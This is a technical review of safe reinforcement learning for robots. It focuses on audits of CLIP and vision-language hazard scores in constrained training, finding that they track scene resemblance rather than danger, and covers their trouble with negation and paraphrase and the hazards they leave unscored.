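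On 17 simulated tasks with accident-free recordings, FISOR, an existing algorithm, produced no safe policies by itself and 15 with PROCO. Adding PROCO also lowered its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the recordings. The safety threshold is lenient. Xue and colleagues divide the cost by 10 and accept any result up to 1, so a policy can incur about ten units of cost per episode and still pass. Safety was poor when they left out either the demand for strictness or the check against data.

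In vision-language-action models, the language model controls the robot instead of judging it. These models take camera images and an instruction, and output the robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first provokes a range of unsafe behaviour from such a model, then retrains it under a CMDP. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the cost of violations fell by 83.58% while task performance rose by 3.85%. This is evidence that constrained training works on large models, but not that a language model can supply the cost.

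*ShieldVLA* comes closer to that. A vision-language model scores the robot's situation against a written rubric, and a safety critic learns from those scores, so nobody has to label costs by hand. The method lets the policy pursue reward where the critic predicts safety and switches it to recovery near unsafe states, instead of weighting cost with a multiplier. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, its cumulative safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average. *VLSA* (2025) argues against relying on training for safety, because training doesn't enforce a boundary while the robot runs.

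### CLIP's score in the multiplier

In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming tried to make Lagrangian training respond to danger before a crash. In a driving simulator, cost usually appears only on contact, and λ changes only after the program has added up the cost. They proposed a method, VLM-Safe-RL, in which CLIP could detect a car approaching a barrier and raise λ sooner.

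The driving policy receives numbers such as speed and distance, not images. CLIP compares each rendered frame with four sentences about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The program averages the cosine similarities within each group, then adds 1 and halves the result to get a score between 0 and 1. The safe score is included in the reward, and the danger score is used to update the multiplier.

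For the update, the program averages the danger score over all the episodes in an epoch, which is one round of collecting experience and training on it. Calling this average c̄, the update moves λ in the direction of

g = (mean cost − d) + β(c̄ − τ),

where d is 25, β is 0.01 and τ, the reference level for danger, is 0.5. If c̄ is above 0.5, the CLIP term pushes λ up.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported that λ rose noticeably faster with the CLIP term than without it, and took this as evidence of anticipation. They also showed one episode in which the danger score rose several steps before a collision.

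With these numbers, the CLIP term can have very little effect. The danger score is always between 0 and 1, so with β = 0.01 the term can never exceed 0.005. Three months later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, checked the logs of 189 training runs and found a typical gap of 15.2 between mean cost and budget.

The program also uses Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each update by the size of recent ones. Adam's first step is the same size whatever the gap, so λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both of two runs that exceeded the budget by 45.45 and 150.40 in the first epoch. The CLIP term could noticeably change that first step only by reversing its direction. In 8,572 epochs, it never reversed the direction set by a nonzero gap.

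Tetteh and Fleming then replayed every update from the logs, with and without the CLIP term. The replay matched the recorded multipliers to within 0.0000007. Removing the term changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any run, while λ averaged 1.26 at the end of one set of runs on a racing track. The faster rise reported in June must therefore have had another cause. In matched runs, the average λ with and without the term differed by up to 0.029, 80 times the term's largest effect, and the random seed determined which average was higher. Mean cost at the end of training was 40.2 with the term and 40.7 without it, both well over the budget of 25.

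### Why an average cannot warn

A larger β would not have produced early warning either, because c̄ is an average and doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Suppose one detector outputs 1 for the ten steps before each crash and 0 otherwise, and another does so for the ten steps after each crash. Only the first would help a driver avoid a crash, but over an epoch of 20,000 steps, both produce the same c̄ and the same change in λ. λ also changes only after the epoch ends, too late to affect any crash in it.

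When the average danger score rises or falls in a straight line with the average cost, the CLIP term does nothing but move the budget. Suppose c̄ = a + b·J_c, where a and b are constants and 1 + βb is positive. Substituting this into the update gives

g = (J_c − d) + β(a + b·J_c − τ) = (1 + βb)(J_c − d′),

where d′ = (d + β(τ − a)) / (1 + βb).

This is the ordinary Lagrangian update with budget d′ in place of d. The factor 1 + βb changes the size of the step but not its direction. A designer could get the same constraint without CLIP by setting the budget to d′.

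On the racing track, c̄ averaged 0.624. Treating it as constant (b = 0) gives d′ = 25 + 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.624) = 24.9988, so the image processing tightened the budget by only about a thousandth of one contact step. A perfect contact detector would have done worse, because it would have loosened the budget slightly. Its average over a 1,000-step episode is J_c/1000, so a = 0 and b = 0.001, which gives a d′ of about 25.005. Even a policy that exceeds the budget is in contact for far less than half of its steps, so the detector's average stays below 0.5.

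The proof does not cover scores that vary independently of cost. If CLIP could recognise near misses, c̄ would be higher for a driver who often came close to other cars without touching them, and a large β could discourage that style of driving. This would be useful, but c̄ would still describe the whole epoch, so it could not warn of what was about to happen in the next second.

The score would have to enter at each step for its timing to be useful, because a cost critic could then connect it to the states just before a crash. In their June paper, Tetteh and Fleming added the danger score to the environment's cost. With one algorithm on the hardest racing track, 20% of episodes ended with more than four times the budgeted cost, compared with 13% without CLIP. Using the score at each step can only help if the score rises before a collision, and on that track it did not rise.

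*SafeDojo* uses a different method to keep short events from being diluted in an average. A separate network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of a trajectory is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities. This cost still doesn't reflect the order of the steps, but a brief, serious risk counts almost as much in a long trajectory as in a short one.

### What the reward bonus pays for

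Since the multiplier term does almost nothing, the main difference between VLM-Safe-RL and ordinary Lagrangian training is the bonus that CLIP adds to the reward. At each step it is

0.1 · κ · (safe score), with κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|,

where m is the average cosine with the safe sentences minus the average cosine with the danger sentences, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor κ is meant to suppress the bonus when CLIP is unsure.

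Because of the absolute value, κ measures how far apart the two cosines are, regardless of which is larger. For a frame with a cosine of 0.25 for safety and 0.22 for danger, m = 0.03, κ = 0.905, and the bonus is 0.057. If the cosines are swapped, so that the frame looks dangerous, the bonus is 0.055. A frame with equal cosines gets no bonus. The formula therefore gives a larger bonus to frames that CLIP scores as clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and hardly distinguishes between the two.

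Without κ, the bonus is about 0.06 at every step, or about 60 over a 1,000-step episode. The returns reported in the June paper included this bonus, which explains why several methods with CLIP had returns of about 64 on the hardest racing track while the constrained methods without it had returns below 1. When Tetteh and Fleming measured the return from the track alone in September, their full method scored 0.06.

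### Results in simulated traffic

The strongest evidence for VLM-Safe-RL comes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Traffic gets denser and maps get larger from its Easy setting to Medium to Hard. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget. The table gives the September catastrophe rates and, in the last column, the change reported in June.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | Difference in points (95% interval) | June result |
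|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) | 30% to 35% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) | 41% to 26% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 33% to 31% |

On Hard, the interval excludes zero, and the run with CLIP had fewer catastrophes in nine of the ten matched pairs. The share of episodes over the ordinary budget of 25 also fell, from 39.2% to 26.0%. On Easy, catastrophes more than doubled, although three runs are too few for a firm conclusion. On Medium, the data are compatible with either a moderate improvement or a moderate deterioration.

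Some of the gain on Hard may come from cars that barely drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. That increase of 23.4 percentage points is larger than the fall in catastrophes. Inactivity may not have caused the fall, though, because the inactive episodes might not have been catastrophes otherwise, and the average return improved from −653 to −468.

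CLIP's judgement of individual frames probably doesn't explain the result. The median κ on Hard was between 0.90 and 0.98, so most frames received nearly the full bonus, and a constant bonus might have worked just as well. The wording of the sentences also made little difference. A generic pair, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", gave a catastrophe rate of 22.2% on Hard, compared with 19.4% for the eight detailed sentences.

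The size of the effect is uncertain because results vary between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings. On the four random seeds that both sets shared, the catastrophe rates on Hard differed by 11.5 points, which is almost as large as the improvement attributed to CLIP.

The June paper had reported a gain on Medium, with an interval from −26 to −5 points, and a failure on Hard. It attributed the gain to merging traffic giving CLIP several steps of warning, and the failure to a multiplier that sometimes grew too little or too much. In the September evaluation, the gain on Medium disappeared and the method helped only on Hard, even though both explanations had sounded reasonable. That evaluation used different policies, more episodes per run and corrected test software, so no single change accounts for the reversal.

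## What image-text hazard scores measure

Training with CLIP's scores reduced catastrophes on MetaDrive's Hard setting, but that does not show CLIP detected any danger. A score can improve training because it responds to something that happens to accompany danger, or because any bonus of the same size would have helped. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare the scores with what was happening around the car.

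In their October 2026 audit, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the score mostly measured how closely a camera frame resembled a racecar on a track, the scene their captions share. The safety gain remained when they held the score's confidence weight constant. Most of the audit's tests used a small version of CLIP and one set of captions, and some other combinations looked better.

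### Do the scores change before a crash?

In their September paper, Tetteh and Fleming tested the timing of the scores on the hardest racing track. They recorded 180 episodes each from policies trained with and without CLIP. They counted a contact-free step as a warning step if the car touched something within the next K steps, with K ranging from 1 to 40.

The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen warning step has a higher danger score than a randomly chosen contact-free step with no contact coming. A score that was always higher on warning steps would have an AUC of 1, and a useless one would have 0.5.

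The test covered the danger score, the safe score, the margin between them and the confidence weight κ. Testing raw and standardised versions of each score on two groups of policies, with six values of K, gave 96 AUCs, all below 0.5 (0.149 to 0.497). Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.61, because contacts tended to come late.

Across 360 episodes, the danger score was lower before contact. This contradicts the main idea of the June paper, in which Tetteh and Fleming showed the score rising before a collision in a single episode.

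For the other three scores, an AUC below 0.5 is not in itself a failure. A safe score should fall before a crash, and so should the margin (the safe similarity minus the danger similarity). With its direction reversed, the margin had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.64 after each episode was standardised, so it contained a little information about coming contacts. Tetteh and Fleming had decided in advance that κ would need an AUC of at least 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps to count as a warning, but it reached only 0.58 even when reversed.

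The June paper also reported AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78 for κ on two racing tracks, and called this a held-out validation of κ as a danger predictor. According to the September paper, those figures concern contact already in progress, and the settings of κ had been fitted to the same frames used to test it. With the original settings, the AUCs were 0.13 and 0.34. Even the fitted version would make a poor alarm, because at a threshold that caught nearly all contacts on the easier track, fewer than 2% of the flagged frames showed contact.

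The September results were puzzling because, shortly before contact, the average frame was less similar both to the captions about safe driving and to captions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

### An audit of policies trained without the score

A policy trained on a score can learn to change it, for example by turning the car to point the camera at a high-scoring view. The October audit therefore used policies that had never received the score. Tetteh and Fleming recorded the policies' driving and scored the frames afterwards, so the score could not have influenced what the car did.

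The main analysis covers three such policies, 180 episodes and 130 isolated contacts. A contact counted as isolated if the car had touched nothing for the previous 20 steps. For each isolated contact, the researchers compared the scores 5, 10 and 15 steps earlier with scores at contact-free moments in the same episode.

That comparison alone could mislead because a car about to hit a barrier is usually near one. If κ simply fell near barriers, it would fall before contact, but also whenever the car passed a barrier safely. The researchers therefore compared pre-contact moments with contact-free moments when the nearest hazard was at a similar distance and in a similar direction. In other versions, they matched moments using the distance to hazards in front of the car and the time until the car would reach them.

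κ began to drop about 20 steps before contact. Without matching, the drop was 0.160 on κ's scale from 0 to 1. Under the five kinds of matching it was between 0.131 and 0.153, or about 0.8 of the standard deviation of κ within an episode. So the score did contain information about coming contacts, and the distance and direction of the nearest hazard could not explain it. But the drop stayed about the same size over those 20 steps instead of growing as the contact got closer.

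A hazard detector should respond most strongly when the hazard is close. The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far and 0.34 when it was near, and the interval for near hazards included zero. The drop was also larger when no hazard lay within 45 degrees of straight ahead (1.80) than when one did (0.79), although the larger figure comes from only eight episodes. The researchers did not formally test either difference, and the intervals for near and far hazards overlap slightly. These comparisons are evidence against hazard detection, but they would not settle the question without the caption experiments.

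### The scene behind the captions

All eight captions describe a car being driven, and most place it on a track. The safe ones include "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and the dangerous ones include "the racecar is off the track and unsafe". Tetteh and Fleming think that a car heading for a collision has often turned away from the track already. Its camera then shows less of the scene the captions describe, so the similarities between image and captions fall, whether or not a barrier is in view.

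They tested this explanation by replacing the four safe captions with different ones and scoring the same frames again. In the table, −0.5 means similarity was half a standard deviation lower before contact than at the comparison moments.

| Captions | Example | Change before contact (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 (−0.87 to −0.19) |
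| Negated | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 (−0.84 to −0.17) |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (−0.73 to 0.00) |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 (+0.03 to +0.86) |

Negating the safe captions hardly changed the result. Within an episode, the similarities for the original and negated captions had an average correlation of 0.95. Captions about a racecar made of cheese also seem to have matched the frames less well before contact, though the interval for that change just reaches zero. Captions about fruit and violins matched better, as one would expect if the frames were becoming less like a racetrack.

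The results for individual captions also fit this explanation. When a car left the track, the similarity between its view and "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" fell by 0.53 standard deviations, although it should have risen. Similarity to the two captions that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

The researchers also tested a score that used only what the captions have in common, the average t̄ of their eight embeddings. Each caption's embedding is tᵢ = t̄ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the part specific to that caption. The score based on t̄ does not distinguish safety from danger, but its drop before contact was 73% as large as the margin's.

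This figure is easy to misread, because it does not mean that the shared part makes up 73% of the margin. The margin contains none of it. If x is the embedding of the frame, the two average similarities are

safe = x·t̄ + x·δ_safe and danger = x·t̄ + x·δ_danger,

where δ_safe and δ_danger are the averages of the particular parts. Subtracting one from the other cancels x·t̄. Suppose a frame has a safe similarity of 0.26 and a danger similarity of 0.24. If the car turns and x·t̄ falls by 0.03, the similarities become 0.23 and 0.21, and the margin is still 0.02. What the 73% shows is that a score with no notion of danger gave a large part of the same warning, so the warning is not evidence that CLIP told safe from dangerous.

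The margin must have fallen for another reason, then, and the way the captions are divided does matter. The researchers tried all 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four. The real division into safe and dangerous gave the third-largest drop, behind two divisions that mixed safe and dangerous captions. The average division gave about a fifth of the real division's drop, and some gave a rise. One possible reason for the real division's large drop is that the safe captions describe the track more fully, with phrases such as "the racing line", and so lose more similarity when the track leaves the view.

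A designer might get much of the same warning without a language model. The variation in brightness across the frame also fell before contact, by about half as much as the margin, and the number of edges fell by about two-thirds as much. The margin's advantage over these measures could have been due to chance.

### The same car from four cameras

Tetteh and Fleming filmed the same simulated racecar drives from the driver's position, from behind and from two points overhead, this time with ten policies. From the driver's position, κ fell by 0.45 standard deviations before contact. The drops from the other cameras were between 0.05 and 0.14, and none was clearly different from zero. The drop from the driver's position had been 0.80 with only three policies, so the earlier figures may also be too large.

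The researchers wrongly predicted that the first-person view would be best in other tasks too. In a task with a simulated car among marked hazard zones, the drop appeared in three of the four views. In another, where a simple robot headed for a goal, it appeared only in the overhead view.

The researchers thought the shape of the hazards might explain the difference between camera views. In the simple robot's task, the hazards are discs two centimetres thick, easy to see from above but almost invisible from the robot's own position. The researchers made the discs 30 times as tall but still let the robot pass through them, so its movements were identical. The first-person view gained no clear advantage, and they found no rule for predicting which camera would work.

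In MetaDrive, the score comes from a top-down image. Across 416 isolated contacts, κ did not clearly change at any point from 40 steps before contact to 10 steps after. MetaDrive is where CLIP's scores seemed to make driving safer, but early warning of contact is unlikely to be the reason.

### A constant in place of the confidence

If VLM-Safe-RL's reward bonus helped because κ picked out the right frames, training should go worse when κ is unrelated to the current frame. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on MetaDrive's Hard setting with two control groups. One fixed κ at 0.85, about its average value in earlier driving. The other used a recording of κ from a different episode, which rose and fell realistically but did not match the camera images. Each trained policy drove 200 test episodes.

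| κ during training | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current frame | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| Copied from another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did at least as well as the real κ, improving on training without CLIP by 10.6 percentage points (p = 0.036). That is less than the 13.3 points the experiment was designed to detect reliably, so the true size of the improvement is uncertain. The 1.6-point difference between the constant and the real κ could easily be chance. The experiment gives no reason to think that κ's response to the picture helped, though it does not prove that the constant and the real κ are equally good.

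The control is slightly weaker than it sounds because the paper describes fixing κ but not the safe score that κ multiplies, so the bonus may still have varied a little with the image. The variation was probably small, since CLIP's similarities cover a narrow range. In the September recordings from the racing track, for example, the danger score had a standard deviation of only 0.0065.

Nobody has established why a nearly constant bonus would reduce catastrophes. A constant bonus at every step adds the same amount to all episodes of equal length, so it can only favour longer ones. A car that barely moves may be able to prolong an episode. That would fit the September finding that many cars trained with CLIP hardly drove, but it is a guess.

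This kind of control gives stronger evidence for FoG's score. With a constant score of 1, FoG would be METRA, and the simulated cheetah flipped far less often under FoG than under METRA. The score must therefore have varied with something related to flipping. The MetaDrive results don't show the equivalent for κ. FoG's score could still have tracked something that merely accompanied flipping, as floor colour did for the DoDont classifier. An easy test would be to score flipped and upright cheetahs on every part of the floor, using negated and absurd sentences as well as the real ones.

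FoG also asks less of CLIP. A flip is visible in the frame being scored, whereas a collision 20 steps ahead may not be.

### Larger encoders and more distinct captions

Most of the audit used ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that cuts each image into 49 patches. It barely separates the safe captions from the dangerous ones, so an image gets nearly the same score against either group. Tetteh and Fleming tried other combinations on the same first-person recordings.

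| Model | Captions | Danger score before contact | Margin before contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Original eight | −0.23 (unclear) | −0.85 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original eight | +0.84 | −0.71 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Two short labels | +0.39 | −0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original eight | +0.29 | −0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two short labels | +0.23 (unclear) | −0.35 |

The two labels were "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". ViT-L/14 is a larger version of CLIP, and Qwen2-VL-7B is a model that answers questions in words. The researchers asked Qwen2-VL-7B whether the image matched each caption and used the probability of "yes" as that caption's score.

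With the larger encoder, the danger score rose before contact, as a warning should. This result held up across 200 different sets of comparison moments. The larger encoder also separated the two groups of captions better. Shorter, more distinct captions produced a rise even with the small encoder, so the choice of captions seems to matter at least as much as the type of model.

This is the audit's best evidence for using such scores, and a designer who needs CLIP would do well to start with the larger version. But the researchers tested negated, absurd and unrelated captions only with ViT-B/32. Tetteh and Fleming leave open whether the larger model's danger score rose because a barrier was coming into view or because some other change in the scene happened to match the captions used for that score. They do not call such scores useless, but they ask designers to test them as measurements before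 crediting them with a safer policy.

### Negation

CLIP also handles negation poorly outside racing. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested several versions of CLIP on multiple-choice questions in which each image had one correct description and three wrong ones. On one set of photographs, the original CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but 3% of the time when the correct description said that something was absent, as in "This image does not include a cat".

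The score was far below the 25% expected from guessing because the wrong answers often named an object that was in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" is false, but it contains the word "dog", and CLIP tends to match the object regardless of the "not". Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Encoders with up to seven times as many parameters did no better, and neither did two newer designs.

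The training data is probably part of the cause. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used to train such models contain a negation. According to *Know "No" Better* (2025), those captions often don't match their images. Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's recall on searches with a negation by 10% by training it further on millions of negated captions. *Not Just What's There* instead adds a separate component for negation and leaves CLIP unchanged.

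This is a practical problem because safety rules often contain negations. One of the four safe captions in the racing experiments was "the car is driving efficiently without collisions", and an encoder that gives little weight to "without" may match it to a picture of a collision. FoG's sentences avoid this by describing both conditions without negation, as "stands normally" and "flips over". A designer can often do the same, for example by writing "an open pit" instead of "a pit with no barrier".

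Models that answer in words also have trouble with negation, though to a lesser degree. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they consistently did worse on negated questions in one benchmark, and that the gap was largest for small models.

Some hazards come from a missing object, such as the guard on an angle grinder. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, had 13 models describe what was missing from pictures of dangerous scenes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each found about 45% of the missing objects in the reference answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 37% and GPT-5.4 found 35%. Of the objects they listed as missing, 75% to 92% were correct. A robot guided by such a model would get few false alarms about missing objects, but it would often train beside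 unguarded machines that the model had rated safe.

The task was open-ended, however, and a designer who already knows that a guard matters can ask about it directly, which would probably work better. Image-text similarity has no comparable remedy. Jiang and colleagues also used CLIP's similarity to choose the better of two descriptions of the same scene, and its choices agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

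### The same instruction in other words

A score should not change when the designer rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested whether this holds for vision-language models that judge a robot's progress on a task. Their benchmark, RoboRMBench, contains 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change single words, some change the sentence structure, and some describe the goal instead of the action.

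Rewording the instruction often changed the score substantially, and could change the verdict from failure to success for the same recording. The problem affected both commercial and open models, and grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably better. *GridWM-Judge* reports similar instability for models judging agents in simple grid worlds, where verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and how the program drew the scene.

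These studies measure task success, and hazard scores might be more or less stable. But FoG's rule has little protection against errors caused by rewording because it keeps only the sign of a small difference. If a frame has a cosine of 0.24 with the desirable sentence and 0.23 with the undesirable one, a rewording that lowers the first by 0.02 changes the frame's score from 1 to α. The change might affect every similar frame, so it would not average out like random noise. A designer can check for this before training by scoring a few recorded episodes with ten versions of each sentence.

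Jeung and colleagues found that dedicated reward models, which learn from robot recordings with known progress, gave much more stable scores. *Robometer* (2026) describes one such model, which starts from a general vision-language model and learns to score progress after every frame, recognise success, and choose the better of two recordings. A dedicated hazard model could learn in the same way, but it would need recordings of accidents or near misses.

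### Newer models as judges

The models in the audit are old. CLIP dates from 2021, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than Qwen2-VL-7B. These newer models can also answer a specific question about a hazard, which removes much of the difficulty with shared captions.

*ShieldVLA* prompts a vision-language model to rate several criteria from 0 to 1 and describes what the ratings mean. For proximity, 0 means that an obstacle fills more than half of the frame, 0.3 that one is clearly close, 0.6 that one is visible but distant, and 1 that none is visible. Because the prompt defines the ratings, a person can check a score against the picture.

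Recent models have had mixed results on related tasks. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) asks models to choose a response to a risky situation, explain the risk and propose the next action. In cases where a robot should continue under restrictions and GPT-6 Astra had chosen the right response and identified the risk correctly, the action it proposed still failed 27.1% of the time. This matters less for a judge, which only has to recognise the risk. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) is more worrying for a judge, because all the models it tested were poor at anticipating what might happen in Bangladeshi road scenes where the danger had not yet developed.

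Neither benchmark scores every step of a robot's movement and compares the scores with later contacts. Work on step-by-step scoring, such as *RoboStep* (2026), measures progress through a task rather than danger. No one appears to have repeated the October audit with a 2026 model, although a repeat could use the same recordings and contacts and change only the scorer.

A better model would still be limited by the camera. ShieldVLA's proximity rating is highest when no obstacle is visible, even if the robot is reversing towards one. In eight of the racing episodes, the car was within 15 steps of a contact while the 90-degree cone ahead of it contained no hazard.

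## Hazards that the guidance does not cover

A robot can learn a dangerous skill even when every score in its training is correct, because some hazards are never scored. This happens when the model was never asked about the hazard, or was not asked at the moment it occurred. A better model would not fix this, though it would make fewer scoring errors, such as CLIP marking an upside-down cheetah as standing or a classifier responding to the colour of the floor. FoG also gives the full skill reward to states with unscored hazards, because any state that passes the designer's one test scores 1.

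### Hazards nobody named

The cheetah's flip test checks only one angle, so a cheetah that lands hard enough to break a real leg still scores 1 if it stays upright. The image version has the same gap. If a person were lying under the robot's feet, CLIP would still compare the frame only with "stands normally" and "flips over", and the upright robot would pass. A model may associate many pictures with danger, but comparing them with these two sentences does not measure that association.

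A complete list of the hazards at even one table would be long. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks for a robot arm. In one task, the user asks the robot to put a phone into water. In another, a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster. In a third, a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards it. A designer who wrote guidance about collisions and spills would probably not have anticipated the cat. Adding sentences to cover more hazards can also cause problems, since FoG failed when it had to satisfy two conditions at once.

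### Hazards in a sequence

Suppose a robot carries a full cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright and nothing is near it. A single frame looks the same whether the robot is moving slowly or fast enough to spill the coffee at the next turn, so a score based on one frame can change only after the spill. A test written in code could catch the problem earlier if the state includes the speed of the hand.

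Two frames are enough to show speed, but detecting other hazards requires a longer record. In one RoboRisk task, the robot first takes a pan that is being heated and puts it on a wooden board. The user then says, "Put the pan in my hands." A hot pan on a board looks like a cold one, so only the earlier scene shows that this pan is hot.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in its own monitor for household robots. To save time, the monitor passed only the last two frames to its larger model, so it missed a hazard because the clues had appeared earlier.

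Some accidents build up without any single bad step. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to check 16 planned commands for a robot arm before the arm moves. It estimates the risk of each command and of the whole group, because an object can slip a little at a time. Without the group estimate, the monitor detected 91.7% of hazards instead of 94.3%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted. Showing the monitor a predicted image of the outcome raised its balanced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for slips and falls but only 2.6 for unwanted contacts, which are often evident from the commanded position alone.

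### Hazards between scored frames

With camera images, FoG scores only every Nth frame, and Yang and colleagues tried values of N up to 20. At N = 20, a five-step visit to the hazard region has a one in four chance of including a scored frame. If it does include one, the program marks that frame and the next 19 as undesirable.

The table shows a five-step visit through a large safe area, assuming that CLIP makes no mistakes and that the visit can begin at any point in the scoring cycle.

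| N | Chance that the visit is scored | Hazard steps marked, on average | Safe steps marked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75 | 4.25 |

The average number of marked steps is five in every row. If each step would have earned about the same reward, the robot therefore loses as much per visit on average at N = 20 as at N = 1. But at N = 20, most of that loss falls on the wrong states, those the robot reaches after leaving the hazard. The program marks each hazard step 15% of the time on average, and each of the first 15 steps after the robot has left 25% of the time.

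The network that predicts future reward receives only the current state, so it cannot distinguish a robot that has just crossed the hazard from one that reached the same spot by a safe route. Its prediction averages the two cases, so the safe route receives part of the penalty for the dangerous one.

The one-in-four figure also depends on timing. If the program counts from the start of each episode, it scores steps 0, 20, 40, 60 and so on. A skill that always enters the hazard at step 45 and leaves after step 49 would never lose reward for it, so training would not discourage it. Starting the count at a random step in each episode would fix this without extra computation.

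### Hazards met while learning

Re-weighting changes the reward for a step the robot has already taken, so the robot usually has to enter a hazardous region, often many times, before its policy learns to stay out. In a simulator, this only uses computing time, but a real robot that falls down a stairwell may be too damaged to try again.

The training rule takes a state into account only after the robot has visited it, although judging the state does not require a visit. A code test can evaluate any list of numbers, and CLIP can score a photograph of a stairwell that the robot has never approached. PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, partly avoids this limitation by applying its cost function to simulated future states.

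*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) measures how often damaged robots fall while finding out which kinds of terrain have become dangerous for them. Trying every hazard four times caused roughly 16 to 18 falls per robot. Two specially designed test runs caused fewer than 0.1 falls and ranked the hazards about as well. For the four-legged Go2, the two test runs gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.67 from relying on the average for all robots.

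Training a monitor on real events has a similar drawback. Shan and colleagues labelled 25,434 short stretches of movement, 7,392 of them risky, by carrying out each one in a simulator or on a real robot arm and recording what happened. Their examples of a knife moving towards a hand show why a designer would want to replace some of this experience with a language model's knowledge.

### Hazards in new surroundings

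After training, the policy runs without the score. If a warehouse adds a forklift lane across a floor that was empty in the simulator, the code for "walk east" will still make the robot walk east.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested how readily a learned movement carries over into a dangerous setting. They built pairs of scenes that need almost the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained vision-language-action models to control robots using only the safe versions. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

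The same thing happened on a real arm, in tests that used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous objects and a soft mannequin for a baby. The model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of their hazardous counterparts. When the task was to hand objects to the mannequin, it completed 89% of the safe versions and 82% of the hazardous ones. These robots follow instructions rather than skill codes, but neither kind of training teaches a robot to stop when the setting changes.

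Adding examples of refusal to the training data reduced hazardous completions on the real arm to 0.4%, with no loss on the safe tasks, which is a very good result for the hazards in the examples. In simulation, most of the remaining failures occurred where the safe and unsafe versions of a scene looked nearly alike, so the models may have learned what particular scenes look like more than what makes them dangerous.

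A monitor that keeps running after training can respond to changes if it remains accurate after them. Shan and colleagues' monitor had a balanced accuracy of 92.1% on new scenes from familiar tasks but 75.9% on four unseen tasks. On the unseen tasks, it still cut the share of trials with a hazard from 29.8% to 17.3%.

### How well models recognise hazards when asked

Chen and colleagues also used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge that could stop the robot. The judge received the instruction and a camera image.

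| Type of hazard | Hazardous cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to a person | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge missed every property hazard, such as throwing a wallet or a ring in the bin, possibly because dropping something into a bin is physically harmless. An average over all seven hazard types would not have revealed this failure.

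The judge's ability to detect hazards depended mostly on the instruction. With both text and image, it flagged 83% of the hazardous cases and 14% of the safe ones. With text alone it flagged 92% and 25%, and with the image alone 24% and 13%. A robot in skill discovery has no instruction, so its judge is closer to the image-only condition. FoG makes up for this by naming the hazard in its sentences, but this covers only the hazards that are named.

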